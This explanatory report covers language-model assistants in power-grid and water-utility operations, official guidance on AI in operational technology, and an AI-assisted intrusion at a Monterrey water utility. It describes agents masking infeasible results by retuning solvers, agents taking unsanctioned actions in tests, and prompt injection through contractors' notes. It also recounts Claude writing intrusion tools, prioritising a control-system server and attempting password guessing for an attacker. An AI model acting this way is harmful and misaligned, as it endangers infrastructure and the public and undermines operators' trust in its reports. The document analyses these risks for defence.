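An operator might ask a language model whether the three identical lines can safely carry 210 MW. The model could plausibly answer that each line carries 70 MW against a rating of 100 MW, so the system is running at 70% of capacity with a comfortable margin. The arithmetic is correct and the answer reads like an engineer's, but it covers only the present loading. If one line failed, the other two would have to carry 105 MW each, so the grid is 10 MW over its secure limit of 200 MW.

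A better design gives the model a solver, ordinary software that calculates the flows. The model runs the solver once with all three lines in service and once for each line's failure. After a failure, the solver returns 105 MW on each remaining line, and a simple comparison with the ratings flags the overload. The model can then rerun the solver with lower transfers until the overload disappears at 200 MW, and explain the result to the operator. The model's fluency no longer affects the numbers, provided that it reports them accurately.

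In *PFAgent*, a system described in the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), the model chooses which tools to run and in what order, and existing software solves the power-flow equations. These equations require the power entering each junction of the network to equal the power leaving it. No simple formula solves them, so the solver guesses the voltages, measures the mismatch at each junction, corrects the guess and repeats. In one example, on a standard test network with 14 junctions, the solver needed four rounds. A model writing out the same calculation as text could make a mistake in any round and still produce believable figures.

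*GridMind* (2025) applies the same principle to harder problems. One of its agents works on optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest generation schedule that keeps the network within limits. Another uses the solver to simulate the loss of each transmission element in turn, then ranks the elements by how severely their loss would affect the network. Argonne National Laboratory, which created the system, presents it as a co-pilot for grid operators.

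If a GridMind result fails validation, the optimal-power-flow agent can adjust the solver's tolerances, try another algorithm or ask the user for clarification. These responses are sensible when the problem is numerical, but a calculation can also fail because the grid has no safe operating point under those conditions. An agent that kept changing tolerances or algorithms until it got an answer could hide the absence of a safe operating point, which would be the study's most important result.

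A solver also can't correct a language model that sets up the wrong study. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four agents, each built on a different language model, on this kind of work. The agents struggled to decide how to search for the "most critical lines", so they missed one whose failure left the optimal power flow with no solution. The paper notes that any power engineer would recognise such a case as a potential blackout, and as more serious than a failure that only makes electricity more expensive. The agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished in the fewest iterations but missed a critical failure.

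In a study of uncertain conditions, the same four agents all reached the correct answer in three iterations, because a single iteration ran many cases in parallel and generated all the data they needed. A broader sweep of line failures would have exposed the missed case too. This suggests leaving fewer choices to the model. A network with 1,000 lines has only 1,000 single-line failures, so software can check every one without using a model to pick out those that matter. With simultaneous failures, it is harder to avoid judging which cases to check, since the same network has 499,500 possible pairs.

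### Tests of power-sector knowledge

When an operator asks what a procedure requires or what usually causes a particular alarm, the answer depends on the model's training or on what it can look up, because a solver cannot help with such questions. In December 2025, EPRI (2025) published results from a test with more than 2,100 questions on 35 subjects. Ninety-four specialists wrote and reviewed the questions.

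Models first answered multiple-choice questions from memory, and then the same questions with web search. For the last phase, EPRI (2026) rewrote a subset of the questions so that the models had to compose their own short answers. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives these scores out of 100, each the median of three runs:

| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with search | Short answers with search |
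|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 88 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 88 | 63 |
| Grok 4 | 88 | 88 | 52 |

The scores give more weight to difficult questions. An easy question, suited to an early-career engineer, is worth one point, a medium question two and an expert question three. A model that correctly answered all ten easy questions, eight of ten medium ones and five of ten expert ones would score 41 out of 60, or 68%, although it answered 77% of the questions correctly.

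Grok 4 narrowly led the four models on the plain multiple-choice test but was far behind on short answers. A utility that chose it for its multiple-choice score would have picked the worst of the four for the kind of question its staff ask. Scores fell by 21 to 36 points between the two tests. Some of that drop may reflect which questions EPRI chose to rewrite, but it is too large to ignore. In EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), the top models scored only 46% to 71% on expert-level questions. Web search added little, and EPRI warns that it can bring in incorrect or misleading material.

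Developers have released stronger models since then, so these scores probably understate the performance an operator could get today. EPRI now adds new models as it evaluates them, and *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* from EPRI still lists weaker performance on short answers among its main findings.

An overall score also reveals little about the kinds of mistakes a model makes. At the Montreal panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that language models invent categories of grid data and sometimes write a request in the wrong database language. Software will usually reject these mistakes, but it will accept an answer that is valid and incomplete, such as the one about 70% loading.

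An earlier test covered situations in which operators would have little time to check a model's answers. In *ElecBench*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) evaluated models on power dispatch. A 2025 presentation of the project, also titled *ElecBench*, lists 1,371 questions and eight models, including GPT-4. The questions include 333 on "black start", the process of restarting a grid after a complete blackout. The project graded the answers for stability as well as accuracy. Stability matters because two operators who ask the same question during a restoration need the same instructions.

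### When operators rely on the summary

EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with tasks where errors are easy to detect and have limited effects, such as drafting and summarising. Summarising outages only partly fits that advice, because omissions are hard to detect. A reviewer can check an outage that Genie has flagged against the evidence it supplies, but has little reason to open a request that Genie has not flagged.

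Abhi Thakur, a vice-president at OATI, told the San Diego Union-Tribune, in an article republished by GovTech, that with Genie "you only have to focus on the important parts". This selective reading accounts for much of the time saved and much of the risk. Reviewers save little time if they still read every request, but if they don't, the second line of defence that the Montreal panel recommended covers only mistakes visible in the report.

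The old method was not necessarily safer, since people who scan hundreds of similar notes every evening will also miss things, and software doesn't get tired. A fair comparison would look at the problems reviewers miss with the tool and without it. CAISO could measure this by giving operators a set of requests with a known conflict, sometimes with a summary that omits it, and counting how many operators find the conflict. CAISO already has a training simulator with 18 operator consoles, according to Mainzer.

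Khuhro presents AI partly as a response to operators having less experience than their predecessors. But operators need experience to notice that a summary has left something out, and they gain some of that experience by reading outage requests. A tool that helps new operators now could therefore mean that fewer people in the control room can check it in ten years. EPRI's alarm assistant has a novice mode that gives more context and longer explanations, which may help, although reading an explanation doesn't give operators the same practice as working one out.

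### Who can see the grid's data

Outage schedules, line ratings and network models show where and when a grid has little spare capacity. An assistant needs this same information to be useful, so a utility has to decide where the language model will run and what data it will receive.

CAISO avoided sending its data to another company by using a supplier, OATI, whose data centres already held it, according to Latitude Media. Genie's models run in those data centres, so nothing has to leave OATI's network, but this makes CAISO more dependent on OATI's security.

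Another option is to run an open-weight model on the utility's own computers, with no internet connection. EPRI's alarm assistant can work this way. The loss in quality seems modest, at least on multiple-choice questions, where EPRI found that the top open models scored about 81% and the best proprietary ones 86%. The same assistant can also run in a private cloud and call a leading company's model, and Raphson can use either local or outside models. Confidentiality therefore depends on how each product is configured.

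EPRI describes the operational data in its alarm assistant, aLLarMa, as "securely segregated" from the language model. In such a design, the model can translate an operator's question into a database query, which ordinary software can run without giving the model access to the whole database. But aLLarMa also uses the model to explain the results, so the model must receive at least some of them. A utility would need to know exactly what data the model receives and whether the company that runs the model keeps it.

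Operators' questions can be sensitive too. To show the value of specialised tools, Khuhro gives the example of an operator who asks which outages affect the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link. Sending that question to an outside model would reveal which link the operator was concerned about, even if the database stayed on site.

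## Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Utilities that use assistants like these have to decide what data the model may see, what it may change and who checks its work. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, gives official advice on these decisions. CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP also contributed, as did several companies that sell network security products, including Darktrace and Fortinet.

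The guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. It covers machine learning in general as well as language models and agents, and it sets out four principles: understand AI, consider how to use it in OT, set up governance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

### Understanding how AI fails

CISA and ASD's ACSC list ten kinds of risk. Some, such as incompatibility with old equipment, come with any new software, while others are specific to AI. A model can drift, meaning it becomes less accurate as the process changes. For example, if a town adds a housing estate, its water tank will empty faster, and a model trained on the old pattern will predict the wrong levels. A model can also be open to prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in material the model reads. False alarms can distract operators or make them shut down equipment for no reason.

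The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that models can hallucinate. In their firmest statement about language models, they therefore say that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

This is narrower than a ban on language models. The agencies also describe how such models could help staff make decisions, automate routine tasks and schedule maintenance. By "safety" they mean physical safety, such as preventing a process from injuring people or damaging property. But they don't explain which decisions count as safety decisions, and these are hard to separate from other decisions. For example, choosing which pump to service first is usually a question of cost, but it also affects safety if one of the pumps supplies a hospital.

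The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to keep up their operating skills and to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. Staff should also know what to do if the output is wrong. The agencies don't say how often or for how long operators should practise running a plant by hand.

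Many organisations would already struggle to run their plants by hand. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said they could do so for more than 48 hours. Plants have been automating for decades, so the figure doesn't measure AI's effects. But it does mean that "revert to manual", the usual fallback in advice of this kind, may only work for a day or two.

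### Whether a job needs AI, and what data it gets

Under the second principle, the agencies advise operators to ask whether an established tool would meet their needs before they consider AI. They also advise operators to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, and to ask whether they can maintain an AI system.

The agencies illustrate this with an invented company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, along with conditions such as rare false alarms and a limit on the network bandwidth the data may use. This is a useful model for a business case, but the only risk the agencies name in it is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would probably be worse. The example also uses predictive machine learning, which an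 operator can score against past failures. Setting a target like this is much harder for a language model that writes advice.

The agencies single out two kinds of data for protection. Engineering data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic, stays useful to an attacker for years. Process measurements, such as pressures and flow rates, lose most of their value quickly, but they may last much longer if they are used to train a model, which can retain traces of them. The agencies recommend not sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside company. They also point out that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government.

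The agencies prefer designs that push selected data or summaries out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent inbound access. If the data goes on to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a holding area where staff can audit it. An intruder who took over the AI system could then read the data the plant had sent, but could not use the same connection to reach a PLC.

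A plant may also acquire AI without looking for it, because some vendors now build it into their devices, and it may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to demand several things in the contract:

- an explanation of each AI feature, with a list of the product's software components and where its models run
- a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
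- a policy on where operating data goes and whether the vendor may train on it
- control over switching AI features on and off

The guidance also suggests asking whether the product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud. A national grid company might obtain all of this, but a small town that buys two PLCs a year has much less bargaining power and might have to accept the standard contract.

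### Governance and testing

In this guidance, governance mostly means deciding who is responsible for what. CISA and ASD's ACSC want senior leaders, control engineers, IT staff, security teams and any AI vendors involved, so that responsibilities are clear before an accident happens. They recommend treating AI as part of the existing security programme, with the same audits and access controls, and adding some measures specific to AI, including checks on prompts and outputs for sensitive data.

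Testing should start away from the plant. An operator can try the system in a rough simulation, where tests are quick to repeat, and then on more realistic equipment, including real hardware that isn't running a live process. The system should go into production for further tests only after that. KUKA's programming assistant already does the first part of this by running a test copy of each program.

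The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI, for example if the quality of the AI's outputs falls too low. Applying such a threshold requires measuring quality, which is fairly easy for a tool that predicts generator failures but harder for one like Genie, whose most serious errors may be omissions.

No standard provides such a measure. The agencies note that international technical standards for AI are mostly about IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They list three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but all three concern the security of AI systems, and a secure system can still give bad advice about equipment such as a pump.

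### Keeping people in control

Under the fourth principle, "humans are responsible for functional safety". How closely they need to watch an AI system depends on what it can do. If it only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest sending these through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They advise more caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices. If AI updates the control logic, they recommend setting triggers, such as a safety limit or a reading from a different sensor, that require a person to step in.

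Operators should also log what the AI system receives and produces, and record its actions under its own identity. Otherwise, an investigator might not be able to tell whether a setting was changed by an engineer or by an agent using the engineer's account.

The guidance also recommends comparing a system's false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a utility uses AI to check the pumps at its forty stations every day, which makes 4,000 checks in 100 days. Four of the checks coincide with a real fault, and the system catches all four. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, or about 40 times. Operators will soon start ignoring the alarms if about 40 out of 44 are false, even though the system's false alarm rate is only 1%.

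The agencies recommend asking for AI outputs that show how the system reached its decision, but they call it an open question whether the available explanation techniques are good enough for OT. This is a particular problem with language models, which can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how they reached the answer.

If an AI system fails, ordinary automation or a person should be able to take over without stopping the process. Operators should add the new ways the system can fail to their safety procedures and incident plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing it.

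### An assistant that suggests pump settings

Suppose the manager of the town's water utility wants to use a language model to save on electricity. Every evening, the model would read the tank levels, the weather forecast and the next day's power prices, then suggest better settings for each station than the present three and five metres. On a night of cheap power, it might suggest filling a tank to 5.4 metres and letting it fall to 2.6 metres the next day.

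The principles don't rule this out, but the agencies' advice would change the design considerably. Scheduling pumping to minimise cost is a standard optimisation problem, so ordinary software should calculate the settings. The language model could collect the forecast and explain the result. The tank levels would go out through a one-way link, and the assistant would have no connection to the PLCs, so an operator would have to enter any new setting by hand.

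The utility's engineers, not the model, would also decide the range of allowed settings. Suppose the tank overflows at 5.8 metres and firefighters need at least 2.5 metres in reserve. The engineers might allow settings from 2.6 to 5.5 metres and have simple software reject anything outside that range before the operator sees it. If the assistant stopped working, the PLCs would return to the old limits. The pressure switch on the motor would stay as it is.

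Staying within the range may not always be safe. A minimum of 2.6 metres may be fine on most days but dangerous when a neighbouring tank is out of service for repairs, so a decision that is ordinarily about cost can quickly become one about safety. Someone has to notice when this happens, and the agencies let the utility decide who.

They also leave open how carefully the operator must check. With forty stations and two settings each, the operator has 80 numbers to check every evening. At one minute per number, this would take an hour and twenty minutes, which might cost more than the electricity saved. At five seconds per number, it would take under seven minutes and still have a human in the loop, but the operator would probably be approving the list without thinking about it. A utility could reduce the number of checks by showing only the settings that changed a lot, but this has the same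 drawback as Genie's summaries.

The one-way link also has a gap. If the assistant reads contractors' notes, a misleading note could affect its suggestion, which the operator would then carry into the control room. The fixed range limits the damage. For a small utility, it may well be the most valuable safeguard, since it is cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

### Which rules are binding

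Some utilities must follow binding rules, though few of these rules mention AI. The strongest in North America apply to the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards that are mandatory in the United States, with fines for violations. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cyber security. NERC has also published advice on AI in real-time grid operations, but it cannot fine a utility for ignoring that advice.

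*AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a weakness in how the CIP standards apply to AI. CIP-010 requires a utility to keep a baseline for important systems, covering items such as the operating system, installed software and security patches, and to control changes to it. But a vendor can update a language model on its own servers without altering anything in that baseline. The model may then give operators different recommendations even though the utility's change process has recorded no change. An employee who connects an approved tool to a new data source can cause the same problem.

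Another standard, CIP-004, governs which people have access to a system. Ampyx Cyber asks how a utility should apply it to an agent that inherits an engineer's access rights. The question matters in practice because agents sometimes take unsanctioned actions, as they did in 10 of 122 runs in tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. These were cyber security tests that did not involve a utility, so the rate is weak evidence about a grid assistant, but a utility should still know exactly what an agent could do with its access.

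The other US texts on energy are weaker. In 2024 the Department of Energy published an assessment of AI in energy infrastructure that distinguished accidental failures, attacks on AI systems, attackers' own use of AI, and compromised AI supply chains, but it imposed no rules. New York's September 2026 order binds the state's utilities, and Utility Dive reports that it cited the risk in a "growing dependency" on AI. The order requires only an inventory of the utilities' AI tools, which is a sensible start because a utility can't supervise tools it doesn't know it has.

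Water utilities have fewer obligations. A 2018 US law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and to prepare emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to go further by having states check cybersecurity during regular inspections of water systems. Several states sued, with support from water associations, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October.

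NIST has been working on a profile that adapts its AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The framework is voluntary, so the profile won't bind anyone unless a regulator or a contract requires its use.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component here is one that directly protects people, property or the infrastructure itself, but that the infrastructure can function without. The Act's recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example and exclude components meant only for cyber security.

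Under the EU AI Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build it to keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The utility that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it and keep the logs. The supplier must also make those supervisors aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

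The pump assistant would probably not be a safety component under this definition if it only chose the cheapest settings within a fixed range, but it probably would be if the utility also used it to warn of dangerous pressure. The US and Australian agencies advise against using a language model for such warnings at all, whereas the EU permits it under strict conditions.

| Text | Who or what it covers | Binding? |
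|---|---|---|
| December 2025 principles | Operators of critical infrastructure | No |
| NERC's CIP standards | High-voltage grid | Yes, for cyber security in general |
| US water law of 2018 | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Yes, for risk assessments and emergency plans |
| New York's 2026 order | Electric, gas and water utilities in the state | Yes, for a list of AI uses |
| NIST's framework and profile | Any organisation | No |
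| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI safety components | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply |

### The coalition's 18 recommendations

On 17 November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that includes companies selling security products for control systems, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The report is addressed to the US Congress and the Administration rather than to plant operators. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry, and argues that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

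The coalition's 18 recommendations cover better basic cyber security, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruption. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) highlights several of them, including stronger requirements for manufacturers to design secure products, protection for old systems that can't be patched, more money for operators with few resources, and closer cooperation between AI developers, government and infrastructure operators. In support, the coalition cites the SANS figure on manual operation and CISA's warnings that attackers have used AI-written scripts against industrial controllers.

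The coalition's support for AI-enabled defences is in some tension with the December 2025 principles but doesn't contradict them. A tool that watches a copy of the network traffic and alerts an analyst fits the one-way design that the agencies prefer, but one that blocks traffic by itself could cut off a command the plant needs, so it comes closer to the active control that the agencies want operators to limit. Several of the coalition's proposals would help operators whatever products they bought, but because its members would gain from public spending on such defences, Congress should want independent evidence before it funds particular tools.

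### Cost, old equipment and enforcement

John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that everything in the coalition's report was good advice, but plants needed it 15 or 20 years ago. Many old control systems are hard to replace, and operators can't even isolate some of them from the rest of the network without serious problems. Strand thinks such recommendations often come from people who don't understand what these plants are like.

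This objection is strong against general security advice, and the coalition's proposals on unpatchable systems and funding answer only part of it. It is weaker against the December 2025 principles, which mainly concern the decision to add AI. A utility that can't secure its existing equipment can follow them at no cost by not buying the pump assistant. Experts quoted in Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* similarly say that plants should fix their existing problems before adding AI. But declining to buy AI doesn't help when a vendor builds it into a replacement PLC, and it doesn't stop attackers from using AI.

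Among utilities that want the benefits of AI, small ones will find the safeguards harder to put in place. A large grid company can spread the cost of contracts, tests, logs and training over millions of customers, but a town's water department may have only a few employees. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that such differences in resources strongly affect who can adopt AI and manage its risks. It recommended helping poorer operators with money, training data and skilled staff. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, in an October 2026 opinion article, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, call for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for smaller ones, with federal support for both. Hands-on help seems more promising than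 another document, because small utilities mainly lack staff with time to do the work. Some AI companies have also begun to give defenders access to their models, but a utility still needs staff who can act on the results.

The law firm Pillsbury calls the principles a useful high-level roadmap but says they leave practical questions unanswered, including how to evaluate vendors and who is liable when something goes wrong. The complaint about vendors seems a little harsh, given how much the agencies suggest putting in a contract, but the one about liability is fair. The agencies advise defining everyone's role in advance, but that doesn't determine whether the utility, the software vendor or the model's developer should pay if an operator accepts a bad pump setting and a main bursts.

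On 6 October 2026 the coalition published a separate paper asking CISA for a binding operational directive on OT, which federal civilian agencies would have to obey. These agencies rely on more than 8,000 buildings, including laboratories and hospitals, with control systems for power, water, heating and access (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). A directive would make some security measures compulsory there. It would not apply to a town's water utility, even though the coalition based its argument partly on recent attacks on hundreds of water systems.

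Making the December 2025 principles compulsory would not guarantee results. Federal agencies already have some mandatory security steps for OT, but government auditors found that they had not met them, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026). A small utility with less money is unlikely to do better. A rule would probably work best for a few cheap measures that an inspector can verify, such as fixed limits on settings, an inventory of AI tools and a yearly exercise in running the plant by hand.

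## The AI-assisted intrusion at a Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an intruder using commercial language models got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, in northern Mexico. One of the models picked out a system close to the utility's control network and tried to log in to it, but failed. The official principles of December 2025 mostly advise utilities on AI they adopt themselves, rather than on attacks like this one.

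### The campaign and the intruder's files

The break-in was part of a campaign against Mexican public bodies that ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered it. *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that Gambit's list of victims includes the water utility, the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry and several state governments. Gambit says the intruder took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure can't be a count of living taxpayers.

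Some of these bodies dispute the story. The tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, the electoral institute said it had not identified one, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken in. Gambit counted nine government agencies as victims, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives 11 organisations plus the utility. None of the denials concerns the water utility, but they are a reason to treat the campaign totals as Gambit's estimates.

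Gambit found the campaign while testing new ways to observe hackers online. It discovered publicly accessible records of recent attacks, including long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Check Point, another security company, says the material came from servers that the attacker controlled. Live Science reports that Gambit published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April. Gambit also asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos reviewed more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written, and published its findings on 6 May.

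Investigators rarely get evidence this good. They usually have only the traces on a victim's computers and have to guess whether a model wrote a particular script. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, had to do some of this guessing about a later campaign that affected municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It inferred the use of language models from a series of scripts that failed and then reappeared with fixes, although many people also program this way. A chat interface for language models on the attackers' own server was firmer evidence. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's findings alongside its own but does not identify the Monterrey intruder.

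Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. Dragos calls the adversary unknown and found no overlap with any group it tracks. The intruder consistently used Spanish, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, but that does little to narrow the list of suspects in Latin America. Gambit doesn't believe a foreign government was involved. The number of people involved is also uncertain, because Check Point describes a single operator and Live Science describes a small group.

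Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) contradicts Dragos' own account on three points. It dates the breach to late 2024, attributes it to a named group, and says that Claude answered questions but supplied no attack tools. The error about tools is the most misleading, because Dragos found that Claude did most of the technical work.

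### What each model did

Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and ran them, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data that came back and turned it into structured reports in Spanish.

The main program Claude wrote was a 17,000-line tool for use after a break-in, which explored the victim's network, collected login details and helped the intruder move between machines. Claude kept fixing and extending it based on what had worked and what hadn't. Claude also wrote a program for controlling compromised machines remotely, and took it from a basic version to one ready for serious use within two days. Dragos found no new techniques and says that nearly everything came from publicly described methods, but it estimates that work which would traditionally take days or weeks took hours.

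Gambit found that the intruder hacked several of the victim organisations manually, which suggests some skill of their own, but they also relied on Claude for ideas about where to go next. Gambit thinks the intruder was after government identity records, and its chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told Bloomberg that the intruder kept asking Claude where else such records might be. Some of the break-ins may therefore have been opportunistic.

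Gambit also gives OpenAI's models a larger role than Dragos does. It says that when Claude got stuck, the intruder asked ChatGPT how to move through a network, which login details would give access to which systems, and how likely the victim was to notice. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### The server near the control network

Once inside the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude found a server running a platform that passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment from a web page. In the town water system described earlier, the platform would be one of the connections the utility added for its managers and contractors.

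Although the intruder had not asked about OT, Claude worked out what the server was for, rated it a high-value target because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority. Claude read the vendor's documentation and then made two rounds of automated attempts to guess the password, all of which failed. The attack stopped at the IT/OT boundary, and the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence of a breach of the OT environment, and SecurityWeek reported that the intruder gained no view of the utility's industrial operations.

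Dragos treats Claude's recognition of the server as its central finding. Suppose a search of the office network returns 300 machines, one of which is the link to the plant. A thief looking for identity records would probably scroll past it, because the name of an industrial product means nothing to someone who has never worked with one. The vendor's documentation was available, but the thief would have needed a reason to look the name up. Claude could examine the whole list and knew enough to see that one entry was different. This saved the intruder some research and, more importantly, gave them a target they had not been looking for.

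Dragos says Claude identified the control platform "independently", in the narrow sense that nobody told it to look for control systems. Claude was following an intruder's instruction to search a network the intruder had broken into, and did not set out to attack a waterworks. A model with that instruction will naturally rank what it finds, and a water utility's control platform is an obvious thing to rank highly. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

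It is hard to know how serious a successful login would have been. The platform could control equipment as well as monitor it, so the right password might have given the intruder direct access to operational systems. The possible harm would then have depended on which equipment the utility had connected and which commands it allowed through the platform. The intruder would have needed to understand the process to cause planned damage, but could have disrupted it by accident without that knowledge.

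### More speed, or less need for skill

Dragos concludes that current models provide no "novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS, or industrial control systems, means largely the same thing as OT). On this reading, Claude sped up an ordinary intrusion into the office network and made OT more visible to an attacker already inside.

Others put more weight on how models lower the skill an attack requires. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers can now act with little or no previous knowledge of control systems. Samuel Linares, who leads OT security at the consultancy Accenture, says in Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that models can guide even someone who knows nothing about OT "into doing very dangerous things".

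Dragos and Ben Am disagree less than they seem to, because they are addressing different questions. Dragos argues that Claude did nothing a competent attacker couldn't already do, while Ben Am is talking about what one particular attacker has to know. Dragos agrees with him on the direction of change, writing that adversaries will need less OT skill and knowledge as models get better at interpreting industrial systems. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, combines the two views in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). It says that AI is lowering the barrier to targeting OT by speeding up the use of existing techniques, and that this enlarges the pool of possible attackers.

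The number of intruders who specialise in office networks may matter more than anything Claude did at Monterrey. Dragos argues that they far outnumber those who specialise in control systems, and that models will steer some of them towards OT. This could raise the risk even if models give nobody a new technique, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 1,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of water utilities, and the number who notice a route to the control network and try it is 20 without models and 400 with them. If one attempt in 50 succeeds in either case, successful entries rise from 0.4 a year to 8. The true success rate might well be lower for the newcomers, who have less skill and perhaps less persistence, as with the Monterrey intruder, who gave up after two rounds.

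Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another case of data thieves getting close to physical equipment. Criminals who mostly stole data for extortion broke into an energy company and said they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes, though this is only their claim.

The Monterrey case is evidence of a lower barrier at only one stage, noticing a route into the control network. Ben Am's statement goes beyond this evidence, because the attacker, who had no apparent OT knowledge, didn't get in. Linares' version also needs other evidence, since nothing dangerous happened to the water supply. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief who now works for the device security company Finite State, makes a more modest claim that fits the case better. He told Alspach that AI lets attackers increase the volume and pace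 of "run-of-the-mill attacks", and that most attacks on OT have not needed anything new.

By August, US officials had also warned about an AI-generated script for attacking industrial devices, and the experts interviewed in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) took much the same view as McConnell. They said AI reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs without fundamentally changing how break-ins work. Anthropic likewise writes in its report that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique, but adds that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

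Dragos' conclusion about capability describes what attackers have done so far and does not establish a limit on what the models can do. The intruder never reached a PLC, so the intrusion did not test what Claude could do with one. Agents that started with PLC access did cause harm in some of the *PLCBench* runs. Developers have also released stronger models since January 2026.

### What the intruder's files can't settle

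The files are good evidence of what happened because they contain the tools Claude wrote and the successive repairs, and the conversations show what the intruder asked for. The files are also fairly good evidence that the attack on the control platform failed, because an intruder who had got in would probably have written scripts for use inside it.

The evidence doesn't show what this intruder would have done without AI. They might have broken into the same utility a month later without noticing the server, given up on the campaign after two agencies, or hired somebody. Dragos says that mapping a network like this by hand takes considerably longer than the few hours Claude needed. Its estimate is credible because the company investigates such intrusions for a living, but it describes a typical case, and nobody timed this intruder working alone.

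How much the intruder knew is also uncertain. Dragos says the adversary "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of OT, but someone with a little knowledge might never have had occasion to show it, because Claude raised the subject first. The evidence that the intruder was a complete beginner at ordinary hacking is weaker still, because they broke into other organisations manually.

Whether AI gave the intruder any uplift also depends on how uplift is measured. Anthropic's report describes it as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. The intruder did no harm to the utility's control network and presumably would have done none without AI, so by this measure there was no uplift in OT. Yet the model clearly changed what the intruder attempted, and a measure based only on harm won't reflect that change until an attempt succeeds.

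This campaign became public because the intruder left their files where Gambit could find them. The attackers in the later campaign were also careless, leaving their prompt history and scripts exposed, and Unit 42 suggests that less skilled people who adopt AI will keep making such mistakes. If that is right, the published cases over-represent amateurs. A careful group could be using models quite differently and would leave investigators much less evidence.

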